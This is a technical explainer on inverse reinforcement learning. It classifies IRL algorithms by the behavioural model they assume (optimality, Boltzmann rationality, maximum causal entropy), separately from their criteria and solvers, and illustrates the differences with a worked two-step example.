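# Analysing inverse reinforcement learning through behavioural models instead of algorithms

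## What must an algorithm assume to infer goals from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead searches for the reward function behind observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, economists had spent more than a decade estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the two fields arrived at much the same equations. The largest published application they know of is in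 Google Maps, where a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

People use IRL for two purposes, and a method can suit one but fail at the other. One is imitation, where someone who cannot write down a reward for doing a task well has a machine learn one from an expert's demonstrations, so that it can do the task as the expert does. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, since a driver trades off many things at once and it is hard to say exactly how. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to the next car. A machine that matches the expert's expected total of every feature then gets the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are, so it doesn't need to learn them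 correctly.

The other use is to find out what the agent wants. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) mention preference elicitation as a case where knowing the reward is a goal in itself. The same is true for a biologist studying an animal, or for anyone who hopes an AI system will act on a person's wishes in situations the person never demonstrated. For this use, a reward function that reproduces the demonstrations but misstates what the agent wants is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) is mainly concerned with this use, as is the discussion from here on.

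### The decision process and its inverse

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it has these parts:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s ("Markov" means that nothing earlier makes a difference);
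- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a, s'), which gives a number for each transition;
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. The return of one run through the process is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and a policy is better if its expected return is higher.

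Most of what follows rests on one further quantity, the optimal action value Q*(s, a). It is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible ever after. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ max_{a'} Q*(S', a') ],

where the expectation runs over the next state S'. Each pass through the recursion shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions, so exactly one function solves it.

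Take a small case. An agent starts in state s0 and makes two choices. Action A leads to a state where both available actions pay 1. Action B leads to a state where one action pays 1.2 and the other pays 0. After that the agent lands in an end state that pays nothing, for good. The first move pays nothing either, and γ = 0.9. Working backwards, the best the agent can get after A is 1 and the best after B is 1.2. One step earlier these are worth

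Q*(s0, A) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Q*(s0, B) = 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08,

so B is optimal.

The inverse problem hides the payoffs. An observer gets the agent's policy and usually the states, actions, τ and γ as well, and has to say what R is. (Real observers get a finite number of runs. Handing over the whole policy is an idealisation, and a generous one.)

### Why behaviour alone settles nothing

Suppose the observer sees someone go to B and then take the action with a payoff of 1.2. Very different goals could produce this behaviour. The most natural explanation is that the person wants the larger payoff and knows how to get it. But they could also be indifferent to everything and go to B out of habit, or they could want the reverse of every payoff and reliably choose the option that is worst by their own preferences.

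Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, where a planner is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still knows only that p(R) = π. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof lets p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

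With no assumption about the planner, any reward can fit the observed behaviour π. The paper argues that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy, does not solve this. It measures the complexity of a planner-reward pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. A very short program can apply p to R to produce π, so no pair that fits π can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs need very little code beyond the code for π. One combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Negating both the planner and the reward in the greedy pair gives a third pair that fits. All of these are close to the minimum possible length, whereas an account of a real human, with biases and limited foresight, will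 be long.

Suppose the pair (p, R) correctly describes a person, where p is the planner and R is the reward. Let −p be the planner that applies p to the negative of whatever reward it receives. Then (−p, −R) yields exactly the same policy and is hardly any longer to write down, so a preference for simplicity gives no grounds for choosing between what the person wants and the exact opposite.

The argument is not conclusive, because program length depends on the programming language, and one can design a language in which the true planner-reward pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann call their results semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. Still, relying on a specially designed language seems a weak basis for a method. More observation does not obviously help either, since they already assume the observer knows the entire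 policy, and watching the same agent in other environments need not separate its planner from its reward. They also adapt a theorem from work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a machine adopts without knowing the true reward, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

The problem of inferring goals from behaviour has been compared to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without an extra premise. Here, that premise is about how wants turn into actions, and it has to come from outside the data. People plainly have such premises, because they judge one another irrational and often agree about it.

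IRL can still work despite Theorem 1 because the theorem ranges over all planners. Assuming a particular planner rules out many reward functions. For example, an observer who assumes that the person plans perfectly can rule out every reward function under which A is better than B.

### Three standard models

A behavioural model is an assumption of this kind, written as a function f from reward functions to policies, so an agent with reward R follows the policy f(R). It is the same kind of function as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, except that its policies can be random. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume one of three behavioural models.

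The **optimality** model is the oldest in IRL; Ng and Russell used it. The agent takes only actions of highest long-run value, so

π(a|s) > 0 only if a maximises Q*(s, a).

Ties are a minor problem for this model. After A, in the example, both actions are optimal and any split between them is an optimal policy, so the reward function does not determine a single policy. Skalse and Abate deal with this by recording which actions an optimal agent takes and ignoring the proportions. A bigger problem is that different people in the same state typically choose differently. Where only one action is optimal, the model gives every other choice a probability of zero, so one suboptimal action in a thousand demonstrations is enough to contradict it.

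The **Boltzmann-rational** model, which Ramachandran and Amir brought into IRL, makes room for slips:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_{a'} exp(β Q*(s, a')).

This is a softmax of the optimal action values. Every action has some chance of being chosen, and mistakes that lose more value are rarer. The papers call β > 0 a temperature, which is confusing because a higher β means less noise. As β grows, the agent approaches optimality, and near β = 0 it picks almost at random. With β = 1 in the example, B's value exceeds A's by 1.08 − 0.9 = 0.18, so the odds in favour of B are e^0.18 = 1.197 to 1, and the agent picks B with probability 1.197 / 2.197 = 0.545.

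The **maximum causal entropy** (MCE) model, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changes what the agent is after. The agent now maximises

E[ Σ γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ].

The entropy H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is. It equals 0 when the agent is sure to take one action and log 2, about 0.693, when it chooses between two actions with equal probability. The weight α > 0 sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that "causal" means each term conditions only on what the agent can know when it acts. Randomness in the environment does not count towards the entropy.

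The solution looks like Boltzmann rationality with a different Q. Consider a single state whose actions have values q(a). The mix of actions that best trades average value against entropy is a softmax, and what it achieves is α log Σ exp(q(a)/α), a "soft" maximum. Put that in place of the ordinary maximum in the Bellman equation and the result is the soft Bellman recursion:

Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ α log Σ_{a'} exp(Qsoft(S', a')/α) ],

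with the policy

π(a|s) = exp(Qsoft(s, a)/α) / Σ_{a'} exp(Qsoft(s, a')/α).

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give a proof. For n actions that are each worth q, the soft maximum comes to q + α log n, so having several good options is worth something in itself. That is what tips the example. With α = 1, and counting the end state as worth nothing:

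- after A, the soft value is log(e^1 + e^1) = 1 + log 2 = 1.693;
- after B, it is log(e^1.2 + e^0) = log(3.320 + 1) = 1.463;
- at s0, Qsoft(A) = 0.9 × 1.693 = 1.524 and Qsoft(B) = 0.9 × 1.463 = 1.317;
- the probability of B is e^1.317 / (e^1.524 + e^1.317) = 3.732 / 8.322 = 0.448.

(Strictly, if the end state also has two actions, an MCE agent goes on collecting entropy there for ever. The amount is the same down both branches and cancels.)

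| Model | Value of A at s0 | Value of B at s0 | Probability of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality | 0.9 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.545 |
| MCE, α = 1 | 1.524 | 1.317 | 0.448 |

### What the MCE agent is doing

The gap of 0.230 between 1.693 and 1.463 has two parts. In the state after B, the MCE agent takes the better action with probability 3.320 / 4.320 = 0.769, so it earns 0.922 there on average, 0.078 less than the certain 1 on the other side. The remaining 0.152 is the difference in entropy, 0.541 against 0.693. The Boltzmann agent behaves the same way in that state, but at s0 it values B as though it were certain to collect the 1.2 afterwards. Rawat and Rust make the general criticism that the Boltzmann model combines noisy choices with a Q* that ignores the noise in later choices, whereas the soft version is internally consistent.

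The two models can disagree about which of A and B is more likely, as well as by how much. The Boltzmann model gives B a probability of at least one half for every value of β, because B has the higher Q*. The MCE agent favours A at α = 1 but favours B when α falls below about 0.30.

Boltzmann and MCE agents also treat branching differently. For example, two routes might have the same total reward, with no discounting, but one can be finished in one way and the other in two. A Boltzmann agent splits evenly at the fork, so the single way gets probability 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. An MCE agent gives each of the three 1/3. Rawat and Rust call the Boltzmann result label bias and treat it as a defect. That seems fair when the extra branch is a real alternative, but less so when it is a near-copy, like a second door to the same train.

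Skalse and Abate give an example in which a person might plausibly behave like the MCE agent. A traveller can take a direct train or a route that is slightly faster if they make every connection. A perfect planner takes the connections, while someone who knows their own limits may well go direct. This example is a convincing defence of the 0.078, but a weaker one of the 0.152, which the agent receives purely for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust say they do not see why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy.

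Their own field derives the same formula from a different assumption. The agent chooses perfectly, but each action carries a small extra payoff that varies from one occasion to the next and that only the agent can see. If these extras are independent draws from a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value), the choices look random to an outsider and follow the MCE policy exactly, with α as the scale of the extras. Having two options worth 1 is then better than having one because the agent can take whichever is more appealing on that occasion. Ziebart and colleagues gave a third justification, which makes no claim about psychology. Among all the policies that match certain averages in the data, the one with the highest causal entropy minimises the worst-case prediction loss.

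Depending on the account, the person who takes the action worth 0 likes to be unpredictable, had a reason nobody else could see, or is hard to forecast. All three accounts give the same function from rewards to policies, so an algorithm that assumes this function will treat the data identically whichever account its designer believes.

What an observer can infer also depends on how rewards are assumed to produce behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. One version assumes only that the person's average shortfall against the best choice vanishes over time. An observer can then learn which action is best, but for any prediction algorithm, there is such a person for whom the total error in the estimated rewards keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. In another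 version, the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally using reward estimates that converge to the truth. In the simplest setting, with a single state, counting how often the person picks each action is then enough to estimate the rewards themselves with shrinking error, if the observer knows their sum.

The impossibility half of that result applies to every algorithm, including ones not yet written, and the running example shows something similar on a small scale. Suppose two programs both assume the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and both have enough data to establish that the agent picks B with probability 0.545. One program looks for a single best-fitting reward function, while the other draws samples from a probability distribution over reward functions. Any reward function that fits, from either program, must make B's optimal action value exceed A's by log(0.545/0.455) = 0.18, because the softmax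 allows no other gap. The shared model and data therefore determine the gap whichever program is used, but they leave open whether the payoffs behind it are 1 and 1.2 or something else.

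## Which algorithms share which behavioural model?

Most IRL algorithms come apart into three choices, which a designer can make more or less separately:

- a behavioural model, which says what policy an agent with a given reward would follow;
- a criterion, which says which reward function to prefer among those that fit the data, or how to weigh them against each other;
- a solver, the numerical procedure that finds what the criterion asks for.

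*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a maximum-entropy behavioural model, in which fraudsters favour actions with high cumulative reward but vary in what they do. It looks for the reward parameters θ that maximise the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, Σ log π_θ(a|s), where π_θ is the policy the model predicts for θ. The solver alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, using sampled trajectories in place of exact averages. Any other solver that maximises the same sum should give about the same result. Replacing the model's softmax policy with an optimal one would be a bigger change, because a single suboptimal action would then make the sum minus infinity.

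### Methods that start from optimality

The linear programme in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the agent to be optimal and puts rewards on states. Label the observed action in every state a1, and let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The value of following the observed policy is then V = (I − γP_{a1})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The reward for being in a state is the same whichever action the agent takes there, so it drops out when one compares actions. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows that optimality then comes down to a comparison of next states. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

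(P_{a1} − P_a)(I − γP_{a1})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Each row is the condition that, from one state, the observed action leads to next states at least as valuable on average as those that action a leads to. The inequalities are linear in R, so a linear programme can search through the solutions.

There are far too many solutions, and R = 0 is always one of them, so Ng and Russell need a criterion for choosing. They prefer rewards under which any single departure from the observed policy would lose a lot of value. The programme maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next-best action, summed over states, minus a penalty λ Σ|R(s)|, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. It also keeps every reward between −R_max and R_max.

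The choice of λ matters a good deal, even in the running example. Let x1 and x2 be the unknown payoffs of the two actions after A, and y1 and y2 those after B, all between −1 and 1. Suppose the agent picks B and then the y1 action, and would have picked the x1 action after A. The sum of the gaps is

0.9(y1 − x1) + (x1 − x2) + (y1 − y2) = 1.9y1 + 0.1x1 − x2 − y2.

Maximising this, minus λ times the absolute sizes of the payoffs, gives:

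- for λ = 0, x1 = y1 = 1 and x2 = y2 = −1, so that the agent is indifferent between A and B;
- for λ = 1.5, y1 = 1 and all the other payoffs 0;
- for λ = 2, all the payoffs 0.

All three answers come from the same model and data. Each makes the observed policy optimal, but none looks much like the true payoffs of 1, 1, 1.2 and 0.

Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares whole policies instead of single actions. Each policy has a vector μ of feature totals, the expected discounted sum of each feature along the way, and the expert's vector is μ_E. The algorithm runs as follows:

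1. Start with any policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most some small ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute an optimal policy for the reward with weights w, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic programme, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that replaces it with a simple geometric projection, so the paper contains two solvers for one problem. Both versions output a list of policies. For any true weights within the allowed size, at least one of these policies does as well as the expert to within ε. A suitable random mixture of them does too, so nobody has to choose among them.

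The algorithm uses optimality only in step 4, as a property of the candidate policies. The guarantee holds even if the expert is trying to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding". But the final w is a poor estimate of what the expert values, because it is only the direction in which the expert still slightly outperformed the candidate policies.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn a mapping from features to costs such that an optimal planner with those costs mimics the expert. They require the demonstrated behaviour to beat each alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. A near-copy of the expert's route need only score slightly worse, while a wild detour must score much worse. For demonstration i with features f_i, an alternative y with features f_i(y) and a measure of disagreement L_i(y), the constraint is

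w·f_i + ζ_i ≥ w·f_i(y) + L_i(y).

The slack ζ_i ≥ 0 is the amount by which the demonstration may fall short. The criterion minimises (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the average slack. To solve it, a planner finds the alternative that most violates each constraint, and a subgradient step then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the violation.

### What slack does with mistakes

Slack lets a margin method accept demonstrations that no single reward could make optimal, but it doesn't turn the method into a model of mistakes. Suppose the data contain only the choice between A and B, with scores w_A and w_B and a required margin of 1. Write d for w_B − w_A. If 90 per cent of the demonstrations choose B, the average slack is 0.9 × max(0, 1 − d) + 0.1 × max(0, 1 + d), which is smallest at d = 1. If only 54.5 per cent choose B, the minimum is still at d = 1. If the penalty on the size of w is light enough, the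 method therefore gives d = 1 in both cases. Its result depends on which action is more common and is largely unaffected by how much more common it is. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 would put the gap in optimal action values at log 9 = 2.197 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) make the related argument that margin methods work poorly when no reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They say this happens often, either because the expert is imperfect or because the planner leaves out something the expert cared about.

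Methods of this kind are still in use. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets IRL up as a quadratic programme in which the observed action must beat each alternative in its state by 1, with slack for each state and action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) also assumes the expert optimised some reward, but its main output is that reward, which earlier margin methods often treated as a by-product. For large problems, slides from Brown University (2024) replace the original linear programme's hard constraints with a soft penalty, in case no available reward makes the policy optimal.

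Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, handle imperfect demonstrators differently, by having the user declare a number ε_k for each demonstrator k. This is the most by which the demonstrator's expected reward can fall short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each limit is a linear constraint, so the remaining reward functions form a set with flat sides, and adding demonstrators can only shrink it. A constant reward function always meets the constraints, so the method needs a further criterion to select a single useful one.

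Kim and colleagues call this model-free, meaning that it has no formula for how often people err. It still contains an assumption about behaviour, namely the ε_k. In the running example, someone who picks B with probability 0.545 and makes no mistakes afterwards loses 0.455 × 0.18 = 0.082 on average. If we ignore the paper's scaling of rewards, a declared limit below 0.082 would rule out the true reward. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume in their theorems that this does not happen.

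### Methods that start from Boltzmann rationality

Ramachandran and Amir treat the reward function as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. Before seeing any data, the user chooses a prior P(R). The Boltzmann model supplies the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrated actions if R were the true reward, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π π_R(a|s),

where π_R is the Boltzmann policy for R and the product runs over the demonstrated state-action pairs.

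Suppose an observer initially considers two candidates equally likely. Under one, the best action after B pays 1.2, as before. Under the other it pays 0.8, which makes A better than B by 0.18. The observer sees ten first moves, six to B and four to A. With β = 1, each move to B multiplies the odds in favour of the 1.2 candidate by e^0.18, and each move to A divides them by the same factor. The final odds are e^0.36 = 1.43, which gives that candidate a probability of 0.59. With β = 10, the odds would be e^3.6, or about 37 to 1, and the probability 0.97. How much the observer can learn from ten moves therefore depends heavily on how error-prone the user assumes people are.

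Real problems have too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the sampler proposes a small change to its current reward function, computes the ratio of the new reward's probability to the old one's, and uses that ratio to either accept the change or stay put. After many steps, it has visited reward functions roughly in proportion to their probability. The drawback is that each proposal requires a new Q*, which means solving the agent's whole planning problem again.

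Much of the later work in this family has gone into avoiding that cost. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the direction of the calculation. Going from rewards to Q* requires planning, but going from Q* to rewards takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max_{a'} Q*(S', a') ].

For action B in the running example this is 1.08 − 0.9 × 1.2 = 0, the correct payoff for the first move. Their neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each Q* value, and how the values vary together. The subtraction turns these into a distribution over rewards. The maximum of several normally distributed values isn't normally distributed, so they approximate it with a normal distribution. Training balances how well the distribution predicts the demonstrations against how far it differs from the prior. They report that theirs is the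 first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, as in Atari games.

That 2026 method uses the Boltzmann likelihood from 2007. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) also adopts it directly, for data that mix several experts with different goals, and focuses on developing a parallel sampler. These papers have changed the solver several times in nearly two decades while keeping the same behavioural model.

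Bayes' rule doesn't require that model. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* puts a prior over smooth reward functions of the features and adds the log prior to an "IRL log likelihood", so its criterion has the same form as Ramachandran and Amir's, but the likelihood comes from the maximum-entropy model.

### Methods that start from maximum causal entropy

The 2010 algorithm by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey uses the same feature totals as Abbeel and Ng. It looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among the many that match the expert's totals. This is a constrained maximisation, and each constraint has a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint affects the solution. Rawat and Rust describe how these multipliers are the reward weights θ and the solution is the MCE policy for the reward θ·φ.

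The same θ also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions under the MCE model. The gradient of the log-likelihood in θ is the expert's feature totals minus those of the model's current policy, so it is zero exactly when the totals match. Gradient ascent repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equation for the current θ, computes the resulting policy's feature totals, and moves θ in the direction of the difference. For example, an expert might take the first of two actions 70 per cent of the time, with a single feature marking that action. At θ = 0, the model predicts a share of 50 per cent. One update with a step size of 1 moves θ to 0.2 and the predicted share to 55 per cent, and further updates move θ towards log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847.

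Economists had used nearly the same loop since the 1980s. Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement assumes an optimal agent with hidden Gumbel payoffs, which gives the softmax form already described. Its standard estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, maximises the likelihood over the utility parameters in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equation for each trial value in an inner loop. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls the economists' formulation and the maximum-entropy one "the same mathematical object".

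Econometrics also has some of the clearest cases of changing only the solver. Rawat and Rust survey several:

- Su and Judd hand the reward parameters and the Q values to an optimiser together, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint. The maximum is the same as for the nested method.
- Hotz and Miller estimate the choice probabilities straight from the data and use them to avoid solving the agent's problem again for every trial value. This is cheaper, but errors in those first estimates carry over into the reward.
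- Aguirregabiria and Mira repeat the second approach, feeding each round's predicted choices into the next. If the rounds settle down, they settle on the nested method's answer.

Hotz and Miller's shortcut changes more than the solver, since it produces different estimates on a limited sample. The other two are about as close to a pure change of solver as real algorithms get.

### Adversarial methods and IQ-Learn

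Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator D(s, a) learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy π to fool it, with a bonus for entropy. In Rawat and Rust's notation the problem is

min_π max_D E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

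GAIL belongs with the MCE methods because it has an entropy term and its derivation starts from maximum-entropy IRL, but it doesn't recover a reward. The best discriminator equals d_E / (d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are how often the expert and the learner visit each state-action pair. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator is 1/2 everywhere, so a reward built from it doesn't distinguish one action from another.

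Adversarial IRL (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues in 2018, gives the discriminator a particular shape so that a reward survives training:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s).

When the learner matches the expert, D is again 1/2, so exp(f) must equal π(a|s), and f is therefore log π(a|s). In the running example, the MCE agent takes the two actions after B with probabilities 0.769 and 0.231. Their logarithms are −0.263 and −1.465, which differ by 1.2, the true difference in payoff. The function g is meant to represent the reward, and h the value of being in a state. Whether training separates the two depends on the environment and the reward.

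Such methods are hard to train because they alternate between updating the learner and the reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) writes maximum-entropy IRL as a contest of the same kind, in which the reward is adjusted to widen the gap between expert and learner and the policy is adjusted to close it. It attributes instability and heavy computation to the nested loops. IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021) removes the contest by searching over soft Q functions alone. Each soft Q function determines both a softmax policy and, through the soft Bellman equation, a reward, so the method needs no separate policy or reward network. According to an analysis by Kang and colleagues, reported by Rawat and Rust, IQ-Learn enforces the Bellman equation only where the expert went, which leaves Q undetermined elsewhere. Kang and colleagues' own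 method, GLADIUS (2025), also uses the soft Bellman equation. It trains one network for Q and another for the expected value of the next state, and maximises likelihood minus a penalty for violating the equation.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents GenPQR, a method that avoids the joint search. GenPQR first estimates the expert's policy by ordinary classification, predicting the action from the state. The logarithm of that policy is a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly under the MCE model. The user then supplies a normalisation, such as the true payoff of one reference action in each state, and the method solves a linear Bellman equation by regression to find the one reward that fits the behaviour and meets the normalisation.

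Here the normalisation alone determines which of the compatible rewards is chosen, so the user has to get it right. For example, a user could give GenPQR the MCE agent's policy from the running example and set the rewards for action A, the worse action after B, and one of the actions after A to 0. The last of these is wrong, since both actions after A have reward 1. GenPQR would then return a reward of 0 for both actions after A and an immediate reward of −0.9 for choosing B. This reward gives exactly the same probability of B, 0.448, but describes an agent with a quite different attitude to B. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the same log-policy idea and add confidence intervals. They suggest that domain knowledge can justify a normalisation, for example when zero is a reasonable reward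 for doing nothing.

### Two models called maximum entropy

The phrase "maximum entropy IRL" covers two behavioural models. The 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues assigns probabilities to whole paths. If the environment has no randomness, the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its total reward. With random transitions the exact calculation is generally intractable, so they assume that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and use an approximation:

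P(path) ∝ e^(reward of path) × Π τ(s'|s, a).

They applied their method to taxi routes around Pittsburgh and modelled the road network without random transitions, so the approximation introduced no error there.

The 2008 formula and the 2010 MCE model can give different predictions when outcomes are random. Suppose a person chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. The expected rewards are equal, so the MCE model, with α = 1, gives each option a probability of 0.5. Under the 2008 formula, the sure option has weight e^1 = 2.718 and the gamble has weight (e^2 + e^0)/2 = 4.195, so the person gambles with probability 0.607. If the gamble pays 4 or −2 instead, its expected value is still 1, but the probability rises to 0.91. A large win affects an average of exponentials far more than a large loss does, so the formula describes someone who likes risk.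 An observer who applied it to a person with no taste for risk would misread their ordinary choices as evidence about rewards.

There is another oddity in the formula. Among the paths on which the person takes the 2-or-0 gamble, it puts a share of e^2 / (e^2 + 1) = 0.88 on winning, although the coin is fair. The path probabilities treat luck a little as though the agent had some say in it. (The algorithm in the 2008 paper avoids this particular error when it simulates, because it extracts a policy and runs it with the true transition probabilities.)

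Both versions are still in use. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines MaxEnt IRL by the path formula. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) starts from an agent that earns an entropy bonus at each step, as in the 2010 model, but then writes the probability of its trajectories in the 2008 form with transition factors. The two agree when there is a single start state and transitions are deterministic, but they differ in the gamble above. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the causal version for games with very many players.

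Summaries of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning don't always agree on which distribution's entropy is maximised. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* describes a distribution over trajectories, while *Learning from Failures* (2025), on aligning language models, describes a distribution over policies. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, although its equations then use trajectories. Bayesian methods produce a distribution over reward functions, so a reader who relied on that sentence could easily misclassify the algorithm as Bayesian.

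### Finding the model inside an algorithm

An algorithm's behavioural model is found in the step that turns a candidate reward into predicted behaviour. If this step computes long-run values with an ordinary maximum and then takes the best action, the model is optimality. If it uses the ordinary maximum and then a softmax over actions, the model is Boltzmann. If it replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp and then applies a softmax, the model is MCE. If it exponentiates the reward of whole paths, averaging over chance outcomes as it goes, the model is the path model of 2008. Most family names describe something other than the behavioural model. "Bayesian" and "margin" refer to criteria, and "adversarial" refers to a way of training.

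| Algorithm | Behavioural model | Criterion | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ng and Russell's linear programme (2000) | Optimality | Largest gap to the next-best action, with a penalty on size | One reward function |
| Abbeel and Ng's feature matching (2004) | Optimality for the candidate policies only | Largest margin over earlier policies, until feature totals match | A list of policies |
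| Maximum margin planning, Ratliff and colleagues | Optimality, with slack | Margin that grows with disagreement | Cost weights |
| Feasible reward sets, Kim and colleagues | Optimality to within a declared shortfall | None until the user adds one | A set of reward functions |
| Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir | Boltzmann | Posterior | A sample of reward functions |
| Variational Bayesian IRL, Bajgar and colleagues | Boltzmann | Approximate posterior | A distribution over Q* and rewards |
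| Gaussian-process IRL | Maximum entropy | Likelihood plus a prior for smooth rewards | One reward function |
| Maximum entropy IRL (2008) | Softmax over paths | Likelihood | Reward weights |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL (2010) | MCE | Likelihood, or equally the highest causal entropy with matching features | Reward weights and a policy |
| Nested fixed point (economics) | MCE, from hidden Gumbel payoffs | Likelihood | Utility parameters |
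| GAIL | MCE | Match the expert's state-action visits | A policy |
| AIRL | MCE | Match the expert's visits, with a structured discriminator | A reward function and a policy |
| IQ-Learn | MCE | Match the expert's visits | A soft Q function, which fixes a reward and a policy |
| GenPQR | MCE | Likelihood plus a normalisation | One reward function |

Some of these entries are open to argument. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the reward selected by Ng and Russell's margin criterion is also the most probable reward in their own Bayesian set-up, if the prior is a Laplace distribution, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. On that reading, maximising the penalised margin amounts to maximising a posterior, and the penalty λ expresses a prior belief that rewards are sparse. The same calculation is therefore compatible with two behavioural models, one in which the observed policy must be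 optimal and one in which it is merely likely. Anyone applying a theorem about optimal agents to that algorithm has to say which model they assume.

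## How can many algorithms be analysed as one function?

Once it is clear which behavioural model an algorithm assumes, one can prove a good deal about the algorithm without looking at anything else in it. Skalse and Abate do this by reducing an IRL algorithm to one equation. Let R* be the reward function that the observed agent really has, and let g be the process that turns reward functions into data, so that the observer sees g(R*). The algorithm assumes that this process is f. With enough data, it settles on some reward function R_H such that

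f(R_H) = g(R*).

R_H would have produced exactly the observed data if the assumed model were true. The analysis does not use the algorithm's criterion or solver, its running time, or the amount of data it needs.

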